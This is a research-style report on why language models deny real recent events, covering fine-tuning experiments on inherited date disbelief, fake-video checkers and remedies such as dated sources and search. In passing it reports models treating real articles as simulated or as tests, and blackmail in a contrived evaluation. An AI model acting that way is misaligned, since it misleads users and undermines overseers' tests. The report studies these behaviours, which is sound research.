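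One of the system's errors involved a video of a real construction accident in which a steel reinforcing bar impaled someone. The first checker called the video fake because it rated such an injury "highly improbable". The second searched for reports, found none and treated that as evidence that the accident had not happened. Because the checkers agreed, the judge had little reason to overrule them.

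The search-based checker's reasoning is sound for some events. Luo and colleagues also describe a fake video about an asteroid hitting the moon. The checker found no reports of an impact and correctly called the video fake. News organisations and astronomers would have reported such a collision, but an accident on a building site may get no coverage.

Suppose each video has a 50% chance of being real before the search, and a search for a fake event never finds a supporting report. If a search would miss a real asteroid impact only 1% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, finding nothing lowers the probability that the video is real to about 1%. If a search would miss a real construction accident 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 37.5%, so the checker should have answered "uncertain" about the accident. Breaking news is often more like the accident than the asteroid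 impact, because few pages about it exist in the first minutes.

The accident was one case, but the search-based checker often called real videos fake. Luo and colleagues tested it on two video collections, FakeSV (in Chinese) and FakeTT (in English, from TikTok). The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Part of the system | FakeSV: real videos called fake | FakeSV: fakes caught | FakeTT: real videos called fake | FakeTT: fakes caught |
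|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker without search | 6% | 50% | 36% | 55% |
| Checker with search | 40% | 71% | 51% | 86% |
| Trained judge | 23% | 92% | 11% | 82% |

The checker with search caught more fakes than the other, but it also called 95 of 238 real videos fake in the first collection and 101 of 200 in the second. Kim and colleagues found a similar rise in false alarms when models looked up academic references in databases. The two video checkers had different instructions as well as different tools, so search alone may not explain the increase. Both prompts began by telling GPT-4o it was an expert in detecting fake news videos, which could have encouraged it to find fakes. The researchers did not test a neutral prompt.

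These errors are denials in a broad sense, since the model called real footage fake. Most probably have nothing to do with the training cutoff, because the researchers did not choose videos that were newer than GPT-4o. In one case, the first checker rejected a real TikTok video on the grounds that February 29, 2024 did not exist. That date is after GPT-4o's cutoff, but the error came from overlooking that 2024 was a leap year.

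The system also explains every verdict. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the explanations 4.87 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average. A viewer who knows nothing about the accident could easily believe a well-written explanation of why it never happened.

### Whether training against misinformation causes denial

None of these experiments trained a language model to resist misinformation and then tested it on true news. The playbook researchers changed the prompt, Sun and colleagues changed the evidence, and Luo and colleagues trained only the small judge. The suspicion that training against misinformation makes chatbots deny real events is plausible, but these results do not establish it.

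The best support comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reaction to the list of persuasion techniques, which shows that making a model more suspicious can lower its belief in true claims without changing its belief in false ones. However, a prompt and a change to the weights can have different effects, and a short reminder was enough to reverse Gemini's reaction. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's work on false premises offers similar evidence, because most of the methods they tested for catching false assumptions also made models reject more true ones.

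Training data could also cause the problem. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful. In the collection behind the playbook, they had rated 76.3% of claims false and only 4.3% true, with the rest unclear. A model that learns from such verdicts could conclude that a claim is probably false because somebody has asked about it. Of the claims rated either true or false, about 5% were true. Evidence that is ten times as likely for a true claim as for a false one would raise that probability only to about 36%. If 95% of the reports that users bring are true, the same evidence should leave the model more than 99% sure that a report is true.

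The judge in the video system shows that training does not always have this effect. It was trained on labelled examples of both real and fake videos, and on FakeTT it mislabelled far fewer real videos as fake than either GPT-4o checker did, while catching 82% of the fakes. The judge is a small classifier that can pick up patterns specific to one dataset, so the result may not apply to a chatbot. But it does show the value of including true reports in the training examples and counting how many the model rejects.

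The argument is even weaker for prompt injection, because it depends on a commenter's guess about Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's fine-tuning study of Gemini, covered in the next section, gives more direct evidence about training because the researchers changed a model's training examples and then measured its doubts about the date.

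## Training experiments on the source of date disbelief

On June 14, 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* They wanted to explain why a model often keeps an unwanted habit after developers delete the training examples that show it. The habits they studied in Gemini were blackmail in a contrived test, expressions of distress, and date disbelief, which they call "date confusion".

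The study concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from example prompts and responses. Another model, called the teacher, often writes the responses, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

### How the study measured doubt

The researchers wrote a test of 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. A grading model checked each reasoning trace and answer for any stated doubt that the year was really 2026. The score is the percentage of responses with such a doubt.

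A model counts as doubting the date if it writes "this must be a fictional future" in its trace, even if it then produces a good summary. Gemini 3 doubted the date in this way when it edited Alice Blair's newsletter.

The test has no documents with false dates, so it would not show whether a student that stops doubting documents from 2026 also accepts one dated 2031.

### Same prompts, different teachers

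For comparison, the researchers needed a model without the habit. They chose Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash doubted the date and Olmo 3 did not. The two models differ in their pretraining, their fine-tuning prompts and the responses to those prompts, so any of these could explain the difference. The main experiment varied only the responses:

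1. The researchers started from Gemini 3 Flash as it was after pretraining, before any fine-tuning.
2. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data.
3. They assembled four sets of responses to these prompts. One was the set in Olmo's own data, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.
4. They trained a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and gave each copy the 800 test prompts.

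Date disbelief persisted in the copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not in the other three. All four copies had the same pretrained weights and the same prompts, so the difference must have come from the responses, and pretraining alone cannot explain the disbelief.

The researchers also gave the test to the teachers. Teachers that doubted the date more tended to have students that doubted it more, but the students inherited only part of the doubt, since each scored lower than its teacher.

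Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than Gemini 3 Flash, so the released version of Gemini 3 Flash can't have got the habit from it. The experiment shows that a teacher can pass on date disbelief, but it doesn't show which Gemini model had it first. Engels and Nanda suggest that once a teacher has a behaviour, perhaps from reinforcement learning, later models can pick it up easily.

### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

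The researchers then mixed the Gemini responses with those from Olmo's data. When they chose at random which prompts got a Gemini response, date disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, so a handful of unusual examples did not cause the whole effect.

The researchers next chose prompts by whether the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one did. In four training runs, they treated these prompts differently from the other 9,266.

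| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Did the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo | No |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes |

Most importantly, the last two rows show that replacing the Gemini responses on about 7% of the prompts removed the habit, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Both changes removed every Gemini response in which the grading model had found a date.

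In an invented example of how this can happen, a training set has ten prompts, one of which asks for a summary of a memo dated March 2026. Gemini's response includes the thought "this date is in the future, so the memo must be fictional". Olmo's response summarises the memo without comment. Gemini's other nine responses show only faint hints of the same habit, such as calling a new product "hypothetical", while Olmo's other nine treat new things as ordinary.

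Let each faint hint count as 1 point towards doubt and the explicit thought as 10. Olmo's responses count the same amounts in the opposite direction. The student doubts new dates if the total is above zero.

| Response to the dated memo | Other nine from Gemini | Other nine from Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9 + 10 = 19 | −9 + 10 = 1 |
| None (prompt deleted) | 9 | −9 |
| Olmo | 9 − 10 = −1 | −9 − 10 = −19 |

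Deleting the memo lowers the total from 19 to 9, still above zero. The student then has no example of how to handle a dated document, so it generalizes from the hints in the other nine. Replacing the response gives it an example of the right behaviour, which outweighs the hints. The signs in the table match the results of all four runs. In a real model the strength of the doubt varies from prompt to prompt, so the score would change gradually instead of switching at zero.

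Engels and Nanda compare their method to activation patching, which Hossain and colleagues used on outdated names. In that technique, swapping in numbers from another run is usually more informative than setting them to zero, and the same is true of replacing a response rather than removing it. Deletion can also mislead researchers looking for the cause of a habit. If any large enough part of the data can produce the habit, removing one part has no effect, so testing the parts one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them contributes.

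The same team also found filtering weak when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on artificial conversations to improve the model's values. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), 52% of the model's replies opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. The researchers removed the conversations that had this pattern and trained again, but the share fell only to 41%.

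Engels and Nanda also tried other groups of prompts: 210 where a response refused the request, 540 where a response played a role, and 2,327 where a response mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these groups affected date disbelief more than the researchers expected.

Blair guesses that Gemini doubts the date because training taught it to expect tests everywhere. If a general suspicion of artificial settings caused this doubt, changing the 2,327 responses in the simulation group should have had an unusually large effect. The lack of such an effect is only modest evidence against her guess, because the grading model put almost a quarter of the prompts in this group and may have applied the label loosely.

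### Seven explanations

The researchers began with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Their results on date disbelief weaken five of them.

| Explanation | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the habit, whatever the fine-tuning data | Contradicted, because three of the four sets of responses removed it |
| The fine-tuning prompts leave the right behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because the same prompts gave different results with different responses |
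| Certain prompts cause the habit, even with good responses | Weakened for the same reason |
| Subliminal learning: a teacher's traits pass through unrelated data | Weakened, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The model learns in pretraining what "Gemini" is like, and fine-tuning calls up that whole character | Weakened in its simplest form, because the three habits responded differently to the same changes |
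| The model infers from the fine-tuning responses what kind of assistant it is, and such an assistant would doubt the date | Still possible, with mild support from the random mixing |
| Mild examples of the habit escape the filter | Still possible |

The deletion runs are further evidence against the second explanation. With the date prompts removed, the fine-tuning data contained no direct examples of how to treat a date. The student still doubted the date when the remaining responses came from Gemini, but not when they came from Olmo. Its default depended on the rest of the fine-tuning data, so pretraining alone can't have determined it.

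Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't share the same base parameters, which rules out subliminal learning as first described, but not every way that a trait could pass between models through data with no visible trace of it. In the original finding, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it, a student inherits a teacher's traits from such data provided that the two models share the same base parameters. However, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites later work in which a teacher's attitudes passed to students from other model families, even after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset.

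The last two explanations in the table are hard to tell apart. Under either one, Gemini's ordinary responses contain something that leads the student to doubt dates. If mild examples are the cause, a strict enough filter should prevent this, but if the student infers a whole character, the filter would have to remove most of what makes the responses typical of Gemini. Engels and Nanda say they don't know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the habit after filtering.

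Other experiments show that training data can shift a model's sense of time without mentioning today's date. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a case in which training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. They built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, while a leading language model was right in 86%. A developer is therefore unlikely to spot every possible cause of date disbelief by reading the fine-tuning data, and has to test the trained model.

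### The part played by reinforcement learning

The version of Gemini 3 Flash that doubted the date in the comparison with Olmo had gone through supervised fine-tuning on Google's usual data but no reinforcement learning. A student model can therefore learn to doubt the date without reinforcement learning of its own, although an earlier teacher model may have needed it.

This agrees with the team's companion study of models without reinforcement learning, described earlier. That study examined awareness of tests, and its other evaluations included opportunities to cheat on programming tasks, harmful requests and 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. Google DeepMind warns that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

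One reader of the companion study asked how the models scored after pretraining alone. Without that score, the comparison shows that the stages after fine-tuning added little, but not how much of the rest came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. The experiment with four sets of responses helps to answer this question for date disbelief, because changing only the fine-tuning responses removed the habit.

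Date disbelief may not be specific to Google's models. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post reported "some quick testing" of Google's open models Gemma3-27B and Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models doubted the date, but "not much more than Qwen". The commenter published no scores and didn't have the 800 prompts, which they asked the team to release. If the result holds up, inheritance from Gemini teachers can't be the only source of the disbelief, because a Qwen model showed it to a similar degree.

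The researchers call their results preliminary. Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* lists both studies under a programme that works with the Gemini teams to bring safety research into released models. The summary doesn't mention a fix for date disbelief.

### Teaching a model a later year

Replacing the 734 responses comes closest to a measured training remedy. The result suggests that developers should keep prompts that involve dates in the training data, but have a teacher without date disbelief answer them. Engels and Nanda were looking for a cause, though, and didn't check whether the improved student could still recognise a false date.

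Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to directly change the year a model treats as current by fine-tuning the smaller OLMo2 model in several ways. They measured both the year it stated and the year its verb tenses implied. The years in the fine-tuning examples largely determine the year a model states. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021 instead of 2023.

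In another version, the researchers added the system prompt "The current year is 2023" during fine-tuning. They tested the model with system prompts that named each year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a model fine-tuned without the system prompt. Its average error fell from 6.8 years to less than six months. The model had learned to use whatever year the prompt supplied, even though the training examples named only 2023.

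The verb tenses barely responded. They matched the year in the prompt 1.7% of the time after this training and 1.4% without it.

Shifting every year in the fine-tuning examples worked better for moderate changes than for the 200-year shift described earlier. With six years added, the model gave the year as 2030, and its verb tenses implied 2029, the target year. With 18 years added, it gave 2041, and its tenses implied 2040. The researchers conclude that nothing they tried reliably moves both the stated year and the year implied by tense. But a chatbot's assumed year only needs to move forward by a year or two, well within the range where both measures moved.

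The method would do too much damage to use in a product because the researchers added the same amount to every four-digit number in the examples. In an example about the Second World War, the war would end in 1951. A safer version would change only statements about the present, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

The researchers also edited selected weights directly. After one edit, the model stated the target year in all eight tests, but its use of tenses still implied a year between 2020 and 2023. Another edit brought the year implied by its tenses within six years of every target, but the model still stated the year as 2022 or 2023. The researchers didn't ask the model to judge a news report in any of these experiments, so the results don't show whether a model that assumes a later year would deny fewer real events.

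*Set the Clock* (2024), an older experiment on outdated answers, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa2 to answer questions as of 2021 or 2022. This worked better than asking for that year in the prompt. The training appears to have helped the model choose newer facts it had already learned, so it would not help with events after its training cutoff.

### Teaching a model to accept new facts

A developer could also write documents that describe it as normal for a model to be used long after its training cutoff, and train the model on them. No published experiment appears to have measured how such documents affect date disbelief, but related work shows what might go wrong.

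The documents could change the model's beliefs even if it recognized them as artificial. In an experiment in *Believe It or Not*, Llama 3.3 70B rated many artificial training documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

Learning to state a fact is easier than learning to act on it. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the values it should have, early versions could list the values but didn't reliably follow them in conversation. Adding example conversations made the behaviour more robust. A model might likewise learn to say that months have probably passed since its cutoff but still call an article from those months fictional.

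Models can also overgeneralize from training examples. The same researchers wrote conversations in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each conversation was reasonable, but the model trained on them asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, if every training example about recent news showed the model accepting a true report, the model could learn to accept any report.

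The clearest example of this danger is the experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* Sutradhar and Roger trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of mostly false facts, and put the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to treat any fact in that part as its own knowledge, which would be useful for safety tests.

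Before training, the model did this for 9% of new facts on simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support a false fact and dismissed the true version as outdated.

With this training, a developer could counter date disbelief by adding recent news to the marked place, and the model would accept it. The training would not help the model tell true news from false, because it teaches the model to trust facts based on where they appear. The developer would therefore have to keep text from users and web pages out of that place.

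The trust also spread a little beyond that place. Sutradhar and Roger looked in the model's activations for signs that it represented a statement as false, such as activity associated with the word "incorrect". After training, these signs were weaker even for false statements in an ordinary part of the system prompt.

Facts dated after the cutoff were the hardest for the trained model to absorb. It often used them but attributed them to the prompt. The researchers scored this as a failure because they wanted the model to present every fact as its own knowledge. But a chatbot given an unconfirmed report about a new finance minister should usually name the source.

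## Tests of supplying the date, dated sources and search

Most people who build a product on a language model can't retrain it. They can only change its context, which leaves five remedies: stating today's date, stating the training cutoff as well, adding important news to the system prompt, labeling documents with their dates and publishers, and giving the model a search tool.

### Today's date

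A model that accepts the date can estimate how much has changed since its cutoff. In Anthropic's *system prompts*, the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 opens with the current date, which software fills in for each conversation. The prompts Anthropic published for later models give the date in the paragraph about the cutoff. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of prompts from the Claude app, shows that the app's prompts also stated the date near the top.

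Google gave similar advice to developers using Gemini 3 Flash. It suggested telling the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and adding the line "Remember it is 2025 this year." An unofficial copy of a Gemini 3 Pro prompt, in Mintlify's *gemini 3 pro*, contains almost the same sentence.

A year typed into a prompt goes out of date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, so the sentence giving the year as 2025 was correct for the model's first six weeks. If a developer left it in place, the prompt gave the wrong year from January 1, 2026, which could have led a model that followed the prompt to doubt real articles from 2026. A copy of Google's Gemini 3 guide in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* (2026) shows that by June 2026 Google had marked the guide as deprecated and was sending developers to newer advice.

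Giving a model the correct date may have little effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a small model can repeat the year given in its system prompt and still use verb tenses that imply a different year. Larger chatbots can also disbelieve the date. Gemini 3 had the correct date when it treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction while editing it, and in another trace it took the correct date as a sign that it was being tested.

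### The training cutoff as well

To work out how old its knowledge is, a model needs both the current date and its training cutoff, and models often place their own cutoffs too early. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.5 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and asked whether OpenAI had secretly switched models. Another user replied that the model had either made up the date or taken it from a system prompt, and that models rarely have information about their own configuration.

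Google's advice for Gemini 3 Flash included a line for this too: "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025." The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the same month for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer has to change such a line when switching models. If the stated cutoff is too early, the model may distrust correct information from its training data, and if it is too late, the model may treat a real event's absence from that data as evidence that the event didn't happen.

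Anthropic goes further and tells Claude how to behave after the cutoff. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asks the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date. The English text of the prompt is on a French page, Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table compares the prompt's wording with that of two earlier prompts in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026).

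| Subject | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, February and April 2026 | Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about later events | Claude "avoids agreeing with or denying" them | Claude "neither confirms nor denies" those it can't verify without search |
| Example of news that may be out of date | "the current status of elected officials" | "current officeholders" |
| When to admit doubt about a memory | If Claude is "not absolutely certain" | If "not certain" |

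Between February and April, Anthropic changed only the dates in this paragraph. The July version is shorter, but its instructions are much the same. The word "officeholders" is an improvement because it also covers unelected officials, such as an appointed finance minister. The November version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), keeps the July wording.

These instructions show what Anthropic wants Claude to do, but not whether Claude does it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version applies only to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search, and none of the versions apply when a developer uses Claude through its programming interface. The developer then has to supply the date and any advice about it.

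The closest measurement is the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 stopped calling real recent papers fabricated when it was reminded of its cutoff and instructed to answer "uncertain". Because the reminder and the instruction were given together, the experiment can't show how much the cutoff date contributed.

A model that follows Anthropic's instruction perfectly would avoid denying real events, but it would give the same reply to a true report and a hoax. It needs more information to tell them apart.

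### Important news in the system prompt

A developer can add information about events after the cutoff to the system prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on July 1. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff and would sound unlikely to it, so Anthropic summarised them in the prompt and linked to its public statement. Anthropic instructs Claude there to confirm the events and writes that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". Anthropic evidently saw denial as a risk, though the sentence doesn't show that Claude had denied the suspension in tests.

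In the notice, Anthropic also warns that things may have changed since it was written, and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. Such notices need to be updated regularly. Anthropic's July prompt for Opus 5 lists Claude Fable 5 as the newest Fable model, the October 30 version lists Fable 5.1, and the November 9 version lists Fable 5.2.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that a Claude 4.6 prompt included the statement "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States" and the date of his inauguration. He explains that without this information, the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its training cutoff and because its training data described Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election.

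The cutoff is at most part of the reason. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on data up to August 2025, according to its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Trump took office in January 2025. The training data probably covered the inauguration, but it also included years of text in which claims that Trump had won the last election were false. The statement in the prompt therefore seems to have helped the model choose between two conflicting things it had learned. Willison notes that Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, whose training data covers a further five months of Trump's presidency.

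This remedy works only for news that a developer expects users to ask about. The developer can list its own products and a few heads of government, but it can't include every election, death and court ruling, and a prompt written last week won't include this morning's events.

### Why a source's date needs a comparison

Documents can cover far more news than a system prompt, but the model can tell how old each one is only by comparing its publication date with the present date. Suppose ministers serve for three years on average, and an article from May 2026 correctly reports that Jonas Vik is the new finance minister. The chance that Vik is still minister is about 89% if the model reads the article in September 2026, but about 37% if it reads it in May 2029.

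The model also has to compare the article's date with its training cutoff. If the article is newer, the model's memory of a different minister doesn't contradict it.

When Ahmed and colleagues changed only the current date beside 50 old documents, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in six cases and Llama-3.1-70B in seven. Adding a sentence that stated when the documents' advice had expired raised the totals to 50 for Qwen and 47 for Llama. With the same information in a small table, both models switched in all 50 cases. Smaller models improved less. With the sentence, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 18 percentage points less often after the advice expired than before, and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 30 points less often.

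The result with dates alone is partly excusable. In an invented example, a page from 2022 recommends ten days of an antibiotic, but doctors changed the advice to five days in 2024. A model reading the page in 2025 can tell from the dates that it is three years old, but not that the advice has changed. It would have to remember the change or suspect one, and the test didn't let it express suspicion in its choice of answer. However, the two large models gave the current answer to 70% and 74% of the study's questions about recent medical changes without any document, so they probably knew more of the 50 changes than they used.

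The models can make the comparison internally. Ahmed and colleagues took 20 cases per model in which the current date affected the answer, and copied the activations for that date from one version of the prompt into the other. This moved the model strongly towards the answer that fitted the copied date, while copying the activations around the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the model compare ordinary numbers. The difficulty seems to be getting the models to use this ability without an explicit expiry date.

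Recognising that a document is old may not help either. When the researchers asked a Llama model to label medical documents as current, superseded or uncertain, it called all 87 outdated ones superseded. It gave the same label to 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones, so it tended to label documents superseded in general. Models also sometimes identified a document as outdated but still followed it in their answers.

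A developer can use a program to rank documents by relevance and date before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on sets of one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when the dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top of the ranking.

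### Dates and publishers as labels

Models use dates when they have several documents to choose from. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 questions whose answers change quickly. In one experiment, they gave models a fixed set of documents that always included the right answer, and varied the misleading documents.

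One of their examples concerns the record for most Grammy wins for Album of the Year. An outdated page reports that two sound engineers are tied with four wins. A newer page states that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is true but answers a different question. The researchers also put new dates on outdated pages, as websites do when they republish old stories. They had a model write false versions of the correct pages, such as one that credits another engineer with six wins.

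| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pages with the right answer | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With redated and false pages too, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

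Outdated pages alone did little to mislead models, because a model can usually find the right answer by choosing the newest page. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents in two earlier tests were older than the correct ones, so models could do well with that rule alone. The rule fails when a newer page answers a different question or has a false date.

The experiment also swapped labels between pages without changing their text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when outdated and correct pages exchanged dates, and by 23.6 points when unreliable and correct pages exchanged web addresses. The models therefore relied heavily on a page's date and publisher, which is sensible when the labels are accurate. But dates are easy to fake, and the false pages in the experiment had addresses such as totally-real-news.info, which are easier to spot than those a careful hoaxer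 would use.

When some pages were false, asking a model to assess each document separately for relevance and reliability before answering raised accuracy substantially. With addresses shown, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. When pages were outdated, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell slightly with the same check, from 64.6% to 62.5%. In FutureBench, a similar instruction mostly made Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstain. FutureBench gave the model one unsourced passage, while this test provided multiple documents and their publishers to compare.

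### One question in four settings

The finance minister example shows what each piece of information can add. Suppose a model's training text ends in January 2026, Vik replaces Anna Berg as finance minister in May, and a user asks at the end of September who holds the post. The chances of a change and the strength of a newspaper report as evidence are the same as in the earlier worked example.

| What the model has | Chance it should give to Vik being minister | Suitable answer |
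|---|---|---|
| No date, so it takes January as the present | 0% | "Anna Berg" |
| Today's date | About 1% | "Anna Berg in January, but she may have left since" |
| Today's date and one newspaper article from May | About 43% | "A newspaper reported in May that Jonas Vik had taken over" |
| Today's date and three independent reports, the latest a week old | About 99% | "Jonas Vik" |

In the first setting, the model has no reason to warn the user that its answer may be out of date.

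Supplying the date leads the model to give a cautious answer instead of a confident wrong one, but the model still can't give the right answer because the date doesn't show who might have replaced Berg.

The article raises the chance that Vik took office to 48%. He may have left in the four months since it appeared, so the chance that he is minister now is lower, at 43%. The model should report what the newspaper wrote and when.

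If the two additional reports in the last setting are as strong as the first and don't copy it or each other, the three together make it almost certain that Vik took office. With the recent report, the chance that he has since left office is also below 1%. Three copies of the May article would have kept the model's estimate at 43%.

Real models can depart from this at every step, by rejecting the date, ignoring the article's age, or counting copies of one report as separate reports.

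### What search adds and where it fails

Search can provide the sources for the last two settings. Hu and colleagues put their 144 questions to 13 models with and without it. Search raised every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts: from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 26.4% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and only from 15.3% to 17.4% for Gemma 4 31B. These scores are far below the 95% that the best chatbots reached in the audit by Suzgun and colleagues. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions come from a set whose writers revised each question until leading models failed it, and the models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list.

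The choice of search tool mattered as much as having one.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

With three of the four tools, GPT-5.4 did worse than it had from memory. Its training text runs to August 2025 and only 21 of the questions refer to 2026, so it already knew many of the answers. Outdated or irrelevant pages may have displaced correct memories, as they did in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, but the researchers who compared the tools didn't test this. Qwen3.8-27B knew much less to begin with and did better with every tool.

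Hu and colleagues then looked for the cause of each failure by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

1. They checked whether the search results contained the information needed for the right answer. If not, they judged whether the query or the search engine was at fault. A typical bad query contains the wrong year.
2. They gave the model only the correct pages and asked again. If it still failed, it had misread the evidence.
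3. If it succeeded, they added the misleading pages. If it now failed, those pages had distracted it.

Problems after the search occurred in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and 100% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Bad queries or missing results occurred in 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. A failure could count in both groups. The percentages are rough because they are consistent with totals of only 18 and 26 failures. Even so, the models more often had the right page and answered wrongly than failed to find it. Google's advice to use the current year in search queries could prevent only some of the failures involving bad queries or missing results.

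Some apparent errors were errors in the answer key. In 76% of those cases, the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

The study counted right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a model with search denied an event outright. In its traces, Gemini 3 found accurate articles and called them simulated. A better search engine would not have changed that.

### Why a model may not search

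Search has no effect if the model doesn't run it. Many systems let the model decide whether to search, and it is least likely to do so when its confidence in an answer is high.

Suppose a model searches only when it estimates more than a 5% chance that its answer is wrong. Thousands of its training texts name Anna Berg as finance minister, so it assigns her name a 99% probability and doesn't search. But that probability applies to January 2026, when its training text ended. There is an 80% chance that she is still in office eight months later, so the chance that "Anna Berg" is the right answer now is only about 79%, and the model should search under its own rule.

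More training text about Berg would raise the 99% but not change the 80%. Models are therefore likely to be most confident about prominent offices, where outdated answers are also most noticeable.

Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 tells Claude to suggest turning on search if it isn't certain of something it recalls, and to point to search for current news and office-holders whether or not it is certain. Only the second rule would help a model that is sure of Berg. Both rules come from the version for chats with search turned off, so they cover only what Claude should advise the user, and Anthropic doesn't publish the rules for when Claude itself should search. The unofficial comparison of app prompts shows a new section called "search_first" at the top of the behaviour instructions for Opus 4.7. The name suggests that Anthropic wanted Claude to search more readily, but the comparison doesn't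 show whether Claude did.

Companies use routers like the one CJR blames for ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture partly because of cost. In Hu and colleagues' tests, search raised the estimated cost of processing text from about 4 cents to 8 cents per question for GPT-5.4 and from about 3 cents to 49 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting any search fees.

A developer could instead require the model to search for certain kinds of question, such as who holds an office, what a product costs or who won the latest tournament. In the example, four out of five such searches would only confirm that Berg is still the minister, but the model cannot predict which search will show otherwise.

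## Invented events presented as recent news

A model that searches more often will find more false pages as well as more true ones. Anyone can publish an invented story under today's date, and a model that has rightly learned to allow for change after its cutoff cannot disprove the story from memory.

### Why a recent date helps a false claim

In the earlier worked example, a user told a model that Jonas Vik had become finance minister. The model gave this a probability of 1% if the change supposedly came three years before its cutoff, and 34% if it came after. A hoaxer can get the higher figure just by choosing a later date. A developer could train the model to be equally suspicious of both claims, but it would then deny real changes that came after its cutoff.

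A search could expose the hoax if accurate pages about the topic existed, but often none do yet. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda from Russia, China and Iran exploits these gaps, known as data voids, to reach chatbots' answers.

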